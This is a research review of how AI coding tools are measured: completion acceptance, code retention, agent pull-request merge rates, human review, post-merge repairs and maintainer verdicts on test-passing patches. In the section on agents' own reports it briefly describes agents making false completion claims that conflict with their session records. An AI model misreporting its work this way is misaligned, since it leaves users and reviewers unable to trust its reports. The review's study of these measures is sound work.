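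Cursor's 81% is a share of lines, while the 46% that Ziegler and colleagues found after ten minutes in their 2022 study is a share of whole completions. If a developer changes one line of a ten-line completion, nine lines survive, but the completion no longer counts as unchanged. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that AI code now lasts longer.

Another way to measure whether developers keep code is to check whether they commit it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 agent sessions from more than 700 public repositories. The developers had installed a tool that records their sessions and marks which committed lines came from the agent. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced was committed. Developers chose not to commit most of the rest, and the agents themselves overwrote some of it.

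The study separates sessions by who wrote the committed code. In sessions it calls *vibe coding*, where the agent wrote more than 99% of that code, 65.0% of the agent's output survived. In sessions where the human and agent both contributed, 55.9% survived. Baumann and colleagues say they can't tell whether the agents' output was better suited to the task in vibe coding or the users were paying less attention.

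Their security results favour the second explanation. They ran Semgrep, which searches code for known kinds of weakness, on each change before and after the commit. Vibe-coded changes, where developers kept more of the agent's code, introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per committed line as code that people wrote themselves, and about 3.2 times as many as code that people and agents wrote together.

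This result calls for caution because automatic scanners raise false alarms, people may vibe-code different kinds of software from the kinds they write by hand, and developers who publish their session logs are an unusual group. But anyone who reads high retention as a sign of quality has to explain why high retention did not come with high quality here.

### Months after the merge

Researchers can follow public code for much longer than an hour, and they have done so partly because they worried that AI code is disposable. GitClear, a company that analyses code, looked at about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that developers were revising or reverting more lines within two weeks as assistants spread.

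*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) seems at first to confirm the worry for agents. The study compared agent pull requests from the more popular projects in AIDev with 6,618 human ones, tracking the functions and classes that each group added in three programming languages. Later commits removed 7.33% of the agents' 7,338 functions and classes and 4.10% of the humans' 8,089. The median time to removal was 3 days for the agents' code and 34 days for the humans'.

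The 3-day figure covers only the 540 or so agent-written functions and classes that someone removed. The other 92% or more were still in place when the study's observation period ended. Timing may also account for part of the gap, because many of the agents' pull requests came late in a dataset that ends in the summer of 2025, which left less time for slow removals to appear.

Pham and Ghaleb's explanation is that agents do more work on documentation and tests, which change quickly. But Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found that lines in test files go longer than other lines before anyone changes them, which is evidence against their claim about tests.

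Their study drew on the same collection and found a much more favourable result for agents. It followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until someone changed or deleted them, or until the end of 2025. Code is rewritten far more often in some projects than in others, so the researchers compared agents' lines with human lines in the same project. They reported a *hazard ratio*, which compares how likely two kinds of line are to change at any given moment if neither has changed yet. The ratio for agents' code against human code was 0.83, where 1 means no difference. By the end of the period, 28.0% of agents' lines had changed, against 34.5% of human lines.

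Almost none of that advantage appeared early. Within 14 days, 9.6% of human-written lines had changed, compared with 8.3% for a group made up mainly of Copilot and Codex and 12.0% for Devin. A dashboard that tracked code for only two weeks would have shown little of the advantage, and one that tracked it for only an hour would have shown even less.

The 0.83 also depends on giving each pull request equal weight, however long it is. If every line counts equally, the difference is no longer statistically significant, because a few enormous pull requests dominate. One of them contains 41.6% of all Devin's lines. Both weightings are defensible, since the first describes a typical pull request and the second a typical line.

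*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reanalysed the same code in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track a line that moves, whether renaming a variable counts as a change, and whether to compare code within projects or across them. In almost all of these analyses, code from Copilot and the other agents that developers supervise lasted longer than human code, though how much longer varied.

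The result for Devin depended on how the data were analyzed. When the statistics treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 cross-project analyses found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in one project tend to change together, in the same commits. Once the researchers allowed for that, only 3 of the 22 analyses still found a difference, as many as they got with randomly shuffled labels.

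They also applied the designs of five published studies to their own data, and in each case changing a single choice changed the result. Those studies had disagreed about whether agents' code lasts as long as human code. On present evidence it probably does, at least in established open-source projects and for the 2025 versions of Copilot and Codex. A vendor's retention figure is hard to judge unless the vendor also gives the unit, the period and the weighting.

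### Why code stays and why it goes

The simplest reason for code to stay is that it works, but it may also stay because nobody has looked at it since. If the theatre's leap-day fix also accepts 30 February as a birthday, the mistake could remain for years because hardly anyone will type that date. Removing a function also takes work, and it takes more as other code comes to depend on it. A developer who finds an agent's solution clumsy but working may reasonably leave it alone.

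Retention also depends on where the code is. Rahman and colleagues tried to predict which of the files that agents had worked on would change after the merge. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that used the code itself scored 0.70, while a simple one that used only the file's size and how often it had changed in the past three months scored 0.78. Files that change often tend to keep changing, so an agent whose tasks happen to involve rarely changed files will have better retention than an equally good agent working on a frequently changed part of the project, such as the sign-up page.

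Developers remove or change code because it was wrong, but also because plans change. If the theatre stops asking for dates of birth, someone deletes a function that worked. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues sorted the commits that changed agents' code by their stated purpose. Bug fixes made up 35.6%, improvements, including new features, made up 38.3%, and 11.7% dealt with things like updated libraries. The shares for human code were similar, at 32.5%, 35.4% and 12.7%.

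Sorting changes by keywords in commit messages is rough, but more than half of the changes to agents' code had a stated purpose other than fixing a bug, so a retention rate is a poor estimate of how much code was wrong. The results also give no sign that agents' code lasts because its faults take longer to surface. If that were the reason, bug fixes should have made up a clearly larger share of the changes to agents' code than of the changes to human code, and they did not.

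### What these measures do well

Acceptance and early retention are quick and easy to measure, and the data cover nearly every user. The 2,047 developers in the GitHub study saw about 3.8 million completions in four weeks, and Copilot logged what they did with each one. To ask developers how they felt, the team sent 17,420 emails, and about one in eight produced a usable answer. Rahman and colleagues needed at least five months of history for each line to find out what happened to merged code, and by then a vendor may have replaced the model.

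A tool whose output is mostly useless should also score badly on both acceptance and retention. If an assistant suggests code in the wrong language, or an agent fills a file with functions that don't run, most people will dismiss the suggestion or remove the code within minutes. Even the inattentive students in the Clover study ignored an average of 36 suggestions each, about twice as many as they accepted outright, and the developers in *SWE-chat* threw away a large part of what their agents wrote. People are evidently still making some kind of selection.

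A low or falling acceptance rate is easier to interpret than a high or rising one. If a team's rate drops from 30% to 10% the day after an update, something has probably broken, and the vendor can find out the same day. If it rises from 30% to 35% over a quarter, the suggestions may have improved, or the developers may be reviewing them less carefully.

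## What does it show when an agent's pull request is merged?

By the time someone merges a pull request, the automated tests have usually run and other people have had a chance to read the diff. A merge could therefore be better evidence about the code than the acceptance of a suggestion in an editor. How much better depends on who merged the pull request and what they looked at first.

### Merge rates by agent and by task

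Much of the research uses Li and colleagues' AIDev collection, mostly the 33,596 pull requests from its more popular projects. A language model labelled each one by purpose, such as documentation or bug fix. The collection stops in mid-2025, so the merge rates describe the agents of that time.

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* that projects had merged 71% of these pull requests. This is a share of all pull requests opened, so those still awaiting a decision counted as not merged. Codex opened nearly two-thirds of the set, so the overall rate mostly reflects its results. Projects merged 51% of the pull requests from the other four agents combined.

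*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower group of 7,156 closed pull requests from the same collection. All were from projects with permissive licences and had at least one review or comment from someone other than the pull request's creator.

| Agent | Pull requests opened | Merge rate, all opened (Ehsani and colleagues) | Merge rate, closed and discussed by someone else (Pinna and colleagues) |
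|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 71.9% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 68.0% |
| All five | 33,596 | 71.5% | 69.3% |

Codex's merge rate is 40 percentage points higher than Copilot's among all pull requests opened, but only 10 points higher among closed pull requests that someone else had discussed. The narrower group leaves out 91% of Codex's pull requests and 56% of Copilot's. The licence condition accounts for some of these exclusions, but much of Codex's lead seems to come from pull requests on which nobody else commented.

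Merge rates also vary widely by type of task. Ehsani and colleagues report rates of 84% for documentation, 79% for changes to the automated testing setup, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance work, which tries to make software faster or less wasteful. A maintainer, who helps run a project and decides what goes into it, can judge a corrected sentence in the documentation at a glance but needs to run an experiment to check that a program is faster.

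Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, collected pull requests aimed at improving performance, up to June 2026. They sampled 1,130 by agents and 1,130 by people from the same population of repositories, matched by week. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's. These rates cover the whole period together, so they don't show whether newer models do better.

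The agents in that study gave some evidence for their improvements about as often as people did (82.3% compared with 80.6%). In both groups, only about half of the pull requests with evidence included a performance figure.

### Why rankings of agents mislead

Agents are given different kinds of work. In Pinna and colleagues' data, bug fixes made up 42% of Copilot's pull requests and 28% of Codex's, while more than half of Claude Code's added new features. When the researchers compared pairs of agents on the same kind of task, only 6 of 64 comparisons showed a statistically clear difference in merge rate, and 5 of those were for bug fixes. This is partly because some samples were small, with only 139 pull requests by Claude Code in the data. The tests also treated pull requests from the same repository as independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is.

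The agents' records also cover different dates. Devin's starts in December 2024 and Codex's in May 2025, and Devin's merge rate rose by about 0.8 points a week. Over the eleven weeks for which Pinna and colleagues had data on all five agents, Devin and Copilot tied at 68%. Statistical modelling can also change the ranking. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimated that Claude's pull requests were significantly more likely to merge than Cursor's, although Cursor has the higher raw rate in both columns of the table.

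Repositories differ even more than tasks, and this can reverse a comparison of merge rates. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, the files that set up servers, networks and access permissions. Some came from what the study calls "silent" agents, whose signature was in the commits although a developer usually opened the pull request under their own name. Projects merged 87.4% of the silent agents' pull requests and 78.9% of people's. But within the same repository, the silent agents' merge rate was 4.0 percentage points lower than people's.

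Both results can be true if agents send a larger share of their pull requests to lenient projects than people do. Suppose one project merges 90% of people's pull requests and 86% of agents', while a stricter one merges 50% of people's and 46% of agents'. If agents send nine-tenths of their pull requests to the lenient project and people split theirs evenly, the overall rates are 82% for agents and 70% for people.

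The gap was wider when the agent's role was disclosed. Projects were 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge a disclosed agent's pull request than a person's for the same kind of change in the same repository. Maintainers may discount work they know came from an agent, or disclosed agents may do worse work. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Barrak and colleagues also found that about a third of the pull requests that seemed to come from people were the work of simpler automation, such as bots that update libraries, so a human baseline that includes them can also be misleading.

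A merge rate also depends on who can merge the pull request. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined 1,262 performance fixes from a later release of AIDev, which adds Google's agent Jules to the other five. Copilot, Devin and Jules open pull requests from bot accounts, so someone else has to merge them. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually work through the account of the developer who gave them the task, and that developer can often merge the result. Developers merged the pull requests opened from their own accounts for 81% of Codex's merged fixes, 84% of Claude Code's and 95% of Cursor's.

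Of the 306 self-merges in the study, 209 happened within an hour of the pull request being opened, and 97% of those had no written comment from a person. In one, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, merged a fix by Codex four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to save a spectrogram's data so that zooming would not recompute it. The new code checked whether it had already processed the current audio, but it never recorded which audio it had processed, so it kept recomputing the data.

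Developers also close their own agents' pull requests, so self-merging doesn't guarantee a high merge rate. Cursor's rate in this study was 42%, below Copilot's 50%. But a Codex merge often shows that the person who asked for the code was satisfied with it, while a Copilot merge always involves a different account from the one that opened the pull request.

### What the decision depends on

If maintainers merge good work and reject bad work, the features of the work should predict the outcome. Qi and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this in this group of studies. They searched 71,677 agent pull requests for performance fixes, first filtering by wording, then having language models classify the likely candidates, and finally confirming each fix themselves. For each fix, they recorded what had made the program slow, how the agent fixed it, how many files the fix affected, which tests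 it changed, and whether the description included a measurement. Projects had merged 57% of the 1,105 fixes closed by late October 2025.

The repository's history was the best predictor of whether a fix was merged. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests merged 33% of these fixes, while those that had merged more than 90% merged 84%. The agent's record with the project mattered in a similar way. Projects merged 37% of fixes from agents they had never dealt with, 31% from agents whose earlier work they had seen but never merged, and 70% from agents with at least 20 pull requests already merged there.

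By contrast, merged and rejected fixes hardly differed in the cause of the slowness or in whether they included tests. Agents had changed tests in 35% of merged fixes and 37% of rejected ones. Measurements were slightly more common in rejected fixes (20%) than in merged ones (15%), but that difference disappeared when the researchers compared fixes by the same agent.

Merged fixes did stand out from rejected ones in one feature of the code: deletions made up a larger share of their changed lines, averaging 0.26 against 0.15. The difference held for each of the three largest agents, and in 50 of the 74 repositories that had both merged and rejected fixes. The share is near 0.5 when a fix rewrites existing lines and near 0 when it only adds code. Maintainers seem to prefer fixes that change existing code to fixes that add a new cache or helper alongside it.

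A project may have merged an agent's earlier pull requests because they were good, perhaps because its developers write clear requests or its code is easy to work on. Its merge history would then be a proxy for quality, so we can't yet conclude that maintainers ignore quality. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes past success with how often a project uses agents, and that it partly measures one person's habits when developers merge their own pull requests.

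The same study also has evidence on the other side. The researchers took 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository, and asked a language model which it would merge without showing it the outcomes. It chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, often citing simpler code and more modest claims. So the fixes usually did differ visibly, even though the researchers' categories had missed most of the difference. The score of 33 out of 40 is probably too high, because the model may have seen some of these public pull requests in training and the merged versions may include improvements that a reviewer had asked for.

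Qi and colleagues also looked at all the pull requests opened in five busy repositories between January and June 2025 to see where agents do worse than people. Agents, nearly always Devin, opened 1,059 of them, and people opened 953.

| Outcome | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else approved it | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
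| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Once a second person had approved a pull request, it was about equally likely to be merged whether an agent or a person had written it. Agents had a lower merge rate overall because they got approval less often and because people merged much of their own work without approval, which Devin's account generally could not do. If we count only merges by someone other than the author, agents and people have about the same merge rate.

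Sometimes a pull request was merged after another with identical code had been closed unmerged. In the repository of crewAI, a tool for building teams of AI agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some text. The pull request received an automated review after two minutes but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

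Rejection is weak evidence of bad code. Ehsani and colleagues examined a sample of 600 unmerged agent pull requests, 38 of which were no longer accessible. They attributed 38% of the 600 to abandonment without meaningful human response, 23% to duplication of other work, 17% to failing tests and only 3% to plainly incorrect code. In Qi and colleagues' study, 61% of rejected performance fixes had no stated reason for rejection, and reviewers had asked for a measurement in only 3% of them.

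An unmerged pull request may still have been useful. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev et al., 2026) describes a Copilot pull request that a developer closed and replaced with their own, which contained all of Copilot's commits and one more. In another project, a developer gave Copilot the same task three times and got three pull requests. The third was merged after the developer again corrected a naming mistake that Copilot had also made in the first. Judged by merges, Copilot failed in the first project and succeeded in one of three attempts in the second, though both developers were apparently working towards a result they wanted.

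### How often a person looks

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined the 33,596 AIDev pull requests for signs of review. It found no recorded review on 61% of them. Only AI tools had reviewed another 23%, and a person had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 16%. These figures include pull requests that were never merged.

A maintainer can read a diff carefully and approve it without commenting. Duma and colleagues counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell silent approval from no review. A person may therefore have read some of the 61%, and some of the 23% that only AI tools had visibly reviewed.

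The figure also depends heavily on the project. In the repositories for which they had pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that a person had visibly taken part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. Their data imply a share of only about 10% for agents' pull requests in the remaining repositories. AIDev took its human pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars, so many of the remaining projects are probably smaller, and some may have only one active developer. This suggests that agents' work gets about as much human attention as other work in the same project, but that a large part of it goes to projects with little review.

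In the shared repositories, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. A developer who gives such an instruction is directing the work and may not have evaluated the rest of the pull request.

Sohail and colleagues studied 7,581 pull requests that Copilot opened after a developer assigned it an issue, all closed between August and November 2025. They defined a human intervention as a comment addressed to Copilot that made it do more work, and found none in 58% of the pull requests. Projects merged 62% of the pull requests without an intervention and 78% of those with one. The comments may have improved the code, but developers may also have commented only on work that was worth saving.

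Pull requests counted as merged with "no human intervention" may still have involved people. Of the 2,729 in this category, 38% contained extra commits by the developer, and another 16% had comments that led to no further work. The remaining 46%, about a quarter of all the merged pull requests in the study, had neither, though somebody may have read the diff before merging.

Peralta and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found that 79% had neither a round of feedback nor a commit by a reviewer. Someone had given feedback or added commits in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests, but in only 1 of Codex's 167, which fits the pattern of developers merging their own Codex work. Merged pull requests from the two agents typically had different histories, so their merge rates are hard to compare even for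 identical tasks.

When reviewers do engage with an agent's pull request, they may work harder than they would on a colleague's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Little is known about what happens when only an automated reviewer checks a pull request. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied GitHub's Copilot reviewer, which comments on pull requests from people and bots. At any given moment, a bot's pull request that Copilot had reviewed was about 21% less likely to merge than the study's baseline of pull requests that Copilot had not reviewed. Copilot may have found real problems. Projects may also turn it on for the bots they trust least, and a person may have looked at many of the same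 pull requests.

In crewAI's repository, an AI review posted from a maintainer's account appeared on 220 of 283 agent pull requests, but someone other than the author approved only 31 of the 283. On 162 of the 220, the AI review was the only comment from anyone but the author. A count of comments by account would treat those 162 as reviewed by a human, so figures for human attention can be too high as well as too low.

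Reviewers can check how Copilot did the work as well as the result, because each pull request links to the session record. A typical record contains 44 steps, and the agent may run several commands or edit several files in each. Reading all of that takes far longer than reading a short diff. Whether a pull request was merged also had little connection with the number of steps. Copilot took a median of 34 steps on its first attempt at pull requests that were merged and 39 on those that weren't, and the total number of steps did not differ significantly between the two groups. Step counts measure effort, and a short session can contain an objectionable step as easily as a long one.

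### Running merged code again

Running a merged change is the most direct way to find out whether it does what its description claims. Qi and colleagues did this for 30 merged performance fixes. They built each program with and without the change, then timed the same operation at three workload sizes, running each version twelve times per size. They counted a fix as successful if it made the program at least 5% faster at the largest size, the difference was statistically clear, and the improvement reached any figure claimed in the description.

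Eighteen of the 30 succeeded. Three made the program faster, but by less than claimed. Of the other nine, six showed no improvement of at least 5%, and three were slower than the code they replaced.

Qi and colleagues also generated new tests for the changed lines and ran them on the old and new versions. Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed the program's behaviour in ways that the description did not mention, on inputs that the pull request's own tests did not cover. In ten of these, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was supposed to handle. One fix changed a *rate limiter*, which blocks users who send too many requests. After the change, it let a blocked user through again once more than 1,024 users were active.

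A maintainer would seldom have spotted a problem from the tests that came with the fixes. In 17 of the 28 cases where those tests ran on the old code, they also passed on it, so their passing did not show whether the fix had made any difference. In four cases, the tests failed on the code that the project had merged.

Thirty fixes are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and Qi and colleagues didn't choose them at random. Each had to include a test change and run without a network, a database or a graphics card. That favours small, self-contained fixes, whose gains are the most likely to vanish in practice, so the true failure rate may be lower than nine in 30. Speed is also unusually hard to judge by reading code, whereas a maintainer can easily see whether a new button appears.

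The researchers also re-ran 23 rejected fixes, all of which had included a measurement, and only 6 delivered at least half of the claimed improvement. They warn against comparing this with the 18 out of 30 for merged fixes, because they selected the two groups differently and tested the rejected fixes much less thoroughly, mostly on workloads that an AI agent had made up. The difference therefore doesn't establish that maintainers pick the better fixes.

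### Repairs after the merge

Faults can also show up later, when somebody has to repair them. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones from AIDev, all in projects with at least 500 stars. For each one, they looked for a bug fix that the same project merged within the next 30 days and that changed at least one of the same files. Because two changes to the same file may be unrelated, they then used a language model to judge whether the fix repaired something the original pull request had introduced. When a researcher checked a sample, 90% of the repairs the model had identified were genuine.

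Among the 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of history, 22.9% had a possible repair and 4.5% had a confirmed one. The study had to use fewer pull requests to compare agents with people over the same dates. In that comparison, confirmed repairs followed 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.7%) and 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.3%). Within repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.39.

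That comparison applies mostly to Codex and Devin in the first half of 2025, because the shared dates end in June and leave only four usable merges by Cursor and no confirmed repairs for Copilot. The method also misses repairs made after 30 days, in other files or as part of a larger change, so the actual repair rates are probably higher for both groups.

This result is compatible with Rahman and colleagues' finding that agents' lines in merged code last at least as long as people's, because the two studies count different things. Rahman and colleagues counted every line that anyone changed for any reason over a period of months, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted pull requests that soon needed a repair. A 200-line pull request with one bad line needs a repair, but its other 199 lines may stay for years.

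The agent that made the faulty change also opened 70% of the confirmed repairs, and people opened 27%. The faulty change and its repair both count as merges, as do a mistake and its reversal, so a team that judges agents by merge counts would reward agents for some of their faults.

When they were merged, the pull requests that later needed repair looked much like the others. They had received slightly less review time and slightly fewer review comments. Within a single repository, though, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a repair. Work that took many attempts was apparently more likely to still contain errors when it was merged.

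Static analysis, the automatic scanning that Baumann and colleagues used to find vulnerabilities, is another way to check merged code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia and colleagues, 2026) used a tool called SonarQube to compare Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, counting new bugs, security concerns and *code smells*, which are signs that code will be hard to maintain. Qi and colleagues summarise the study as finding that a merge gives little information about the quality of the resulting code. SonarQube's warnings are weaker evidence than a failed run, since many of the issues it flags never cause a fault that a user would notice. The sample also includes only 15 pull requests by Claude Code, too few to judge that agent.

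### The case for counting merges

Even given these studies, a merge has the advantage that it usually records who approved the change. That person had the authority to refuse it, and colleagues can ask them about it if it goes wrong. An accepted suggestion rarely leaves such a record, and an agent faces no consequences for wrongly reporting its own task as finished. Open-source maintainers also have to deal with any problems in what they merge, which gives them a reason to be careful.

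*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing pull requests, and most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. They wanted credible evidence that the code worked and to know clearly who was accountable for it. The survey recorded what reviewers said they look for and didn't observe them at work.

Maintainers also use knowledge that automated tests don't capture. They can reject a patch that passes every test if they don't want the feature or if a simpler solution exists. In one of Qi and colleagues' cases, Copilot wrote a new service to save users' names and email addresses for reuse. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project already had a system that could do this.

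Most merged work seems acceptable to the people who use it. More than 95% of the agent merges that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed for a full 30 days had no confirmed repair in that time. Some faults will have gone unnoticed, as the re-run performance fixes suggest can happen, but busy projects with hundreds of stars would have repaired merged agent code much more often if most of it were broken.

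This argument is stronger for some merges than for others, but a count of merged pull requests doesn't distinguish between them. If a second person read, approved and merged the diff, someone who didn't ask for the work has judged it. In Qi and colleagues' data, someone other than the author had approved 28% of the merged fixes, compared with 1% of the rejected ones. The owner of wavesurfer.js also took responsibility for the Codex fix that saved no work, but merged it four minutes after opening it.

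## What does it show when a task is marked as done?

A merge always means that the code is now part of the project, but "done" can mean several things, so anyone who reports a task completion rate has to choose who or what decides when a task is done. When an agent works on the theatre's leap-day bug, it may report that it has finished. The project's tests may pass. A second AI model may read the session record and rate the job a success. The developer may write "great, thanks", or may just stop replying. Days later, a colleague may move the bug's entry to "Done" in the team's *issue tracker*, the software that lists its bugs and planned work.

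These verdicts often depend on one another. Suppose the fix also accepts 30 February, and no test tries that date. Because that one test is missing, the other tests pass, the agent reports that they passed, the second model finds the report in the record, the developer sees nothing wrong, and the colleague closes the entry.

### The agent's own report

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the record so far, chooses an action such as running a command, receives the result and chooses again. The loop ends when the model writes a message without requesting another action, and control returns to the user. Logging software can easily record that moment as a completion, and Datadog's count of completed Codex turns apparently does this. Such a count would include turns in which the agent fixed a bug, wrongly concluded that it had, or stopped to ask which of two date functions to change.

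*AgentSWE* (2026) suggests how far a finished session can be from a working program. In this benchmark, coding agents build or improve other AI agents from written requirements, and researchers test the results on cases the builders have not seen. The strongest builders averaged scores of only 19.1 when creating an agent and 31.6 when editing one. Builders repeatedly produced programs that looked complete but did not work, and made claims of completion that conflicted with their session records. The assignments are hard, so agents probably make fewer false claims about a three-line fix.

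### Passing the tests

It is harder for an agent to get faulty work past a test suite than past a reader, provided the agent cannot change the tests. Many published scores for coding agents are based on such tests. *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, contains 500 past issues from 12 open-source projects. The agent gets an issue and the code as it stood at the time, and an automated grader runs tests to check whether the agent's patch resolves the issue.

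In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an experiment testing whether the projects' maintainers would agree with that grader. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These projects account for 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from four Claude models and GPT-5, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the grader was rejecting good work.

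The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects as they stood at the time. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted the patch or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, and METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

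After that adjustment, the maintainers' merge rate was still an average of 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. METR's summary is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass. Its averages with and without the adjustment imply that maintainers rejected about 60% of passing patches, or about 40% after allowing for noise.

Only some of those rejections point to faults in the tests. Some patches failed to solve the issue or broke other code, which the tests should ideally have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to judge. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality.

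METR stresses that the agents had no chance to revise their work, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. It does not claim that the agents could not write mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The design also helped the agents in some ways, because METR removed stray debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests. However, the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already in their projects, and this could have put the agents at a disadvantage.

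The tests were much more reliable when they failed a patch than when they passed one. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and maintainers found a valid patch among them for only one issue. People had already screened this benchmark for tests that would reject correct fixes, so an ordinary project's tests may reject correct fixes more often.

METR also found that the maintainers' verdicts improved 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. It calls the evidence for this difference weak, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the models that led the field on release.

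Two benchmarks with later models suggest that a large gap remains between passing tests and finishing a job, although neither repeats METR's experiment. In one of them, *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user brings up requirements over a long coding session, which adds the back-and-forth that METR's agents lacked. With a neutral user, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each resolved 29.3% of the tasks. With a user designed to behave like a nitpicking expert, the number of exchanges nearly doubled, but GPT-5.5 fell to 25.3% and Opus 4.8 to 22.7%.

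The reported rates are all multiples of one seventy-fifth, so the study seems to have used 75 tasks, and these falls amount to only three and five tasks. Still, there is no sign that the extra exchanges helped. The failures the study tracks include ignoring a requirement from an earlier turn and breaking something that worked while adding something new. A maintainer's comments on one finished patch would be simpler to act on, so METR's caveat still applies.

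The other benchmark, SWE-CoWork, places agents in a simulated software company. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes 101 assignments in 101 repositories, each with 26 simulated colleagues who hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change fixes the reported problem, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

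Some of that difference comes from whether the rate counts tests or whole assignments. An agent that passed six out of ten tests on every assignment would have a 60% test pass rate and, presumably, a 0% completion rate. Either figure could be advertised as a success rate.

### A model reads the session

Most work inside a company has no tests written in advance, and asking people to rate every session would be tedious. OpenAI has instead used a model to estimate how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them, and it outlines the method in *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

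OpenAI used an "agentic classifier" to label tasks as successes or failures. This is apparently an AI agent that looks for evidence of how each task turned out. OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty, using an estimate of how long each would take a person. It included only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth" outcome, and left out those where the classifier was uncertain. It also omitted any point on the graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

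OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", gave new figures on 18 November. Between March and October, agents' success rate without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so these figures shouldn't be read as a continuation of September's.

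Leaving out uncertain cases can change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks, the classifier finds a clear outcome for 50, and 23 of those are successes. The measured success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23%, if the other 50 all failed, to 73%, if they all succeeded. Tasks with a clear outcome are probably more like ordinary programming, where a run either crashes or doesn't, than like deciding which experiment to try next. It is hard to guess which kind of task agents do better on, so the bias could go in either direction.

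The phrase "without human intervention" also makes the standard stricter than it may sound. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so counting all successes would give more than twice the number of unaided ones. A researcher who steers an agent twice and gets a working result may well regard the task as done.

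OpenAI cautions that the rise since March could come partly from changes in what researchers delegate. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, the unaided success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Suppose agents did only these two jobs and did not improve at either. If monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of their tasks, the overall success rate would still rise from 36% to 57%.

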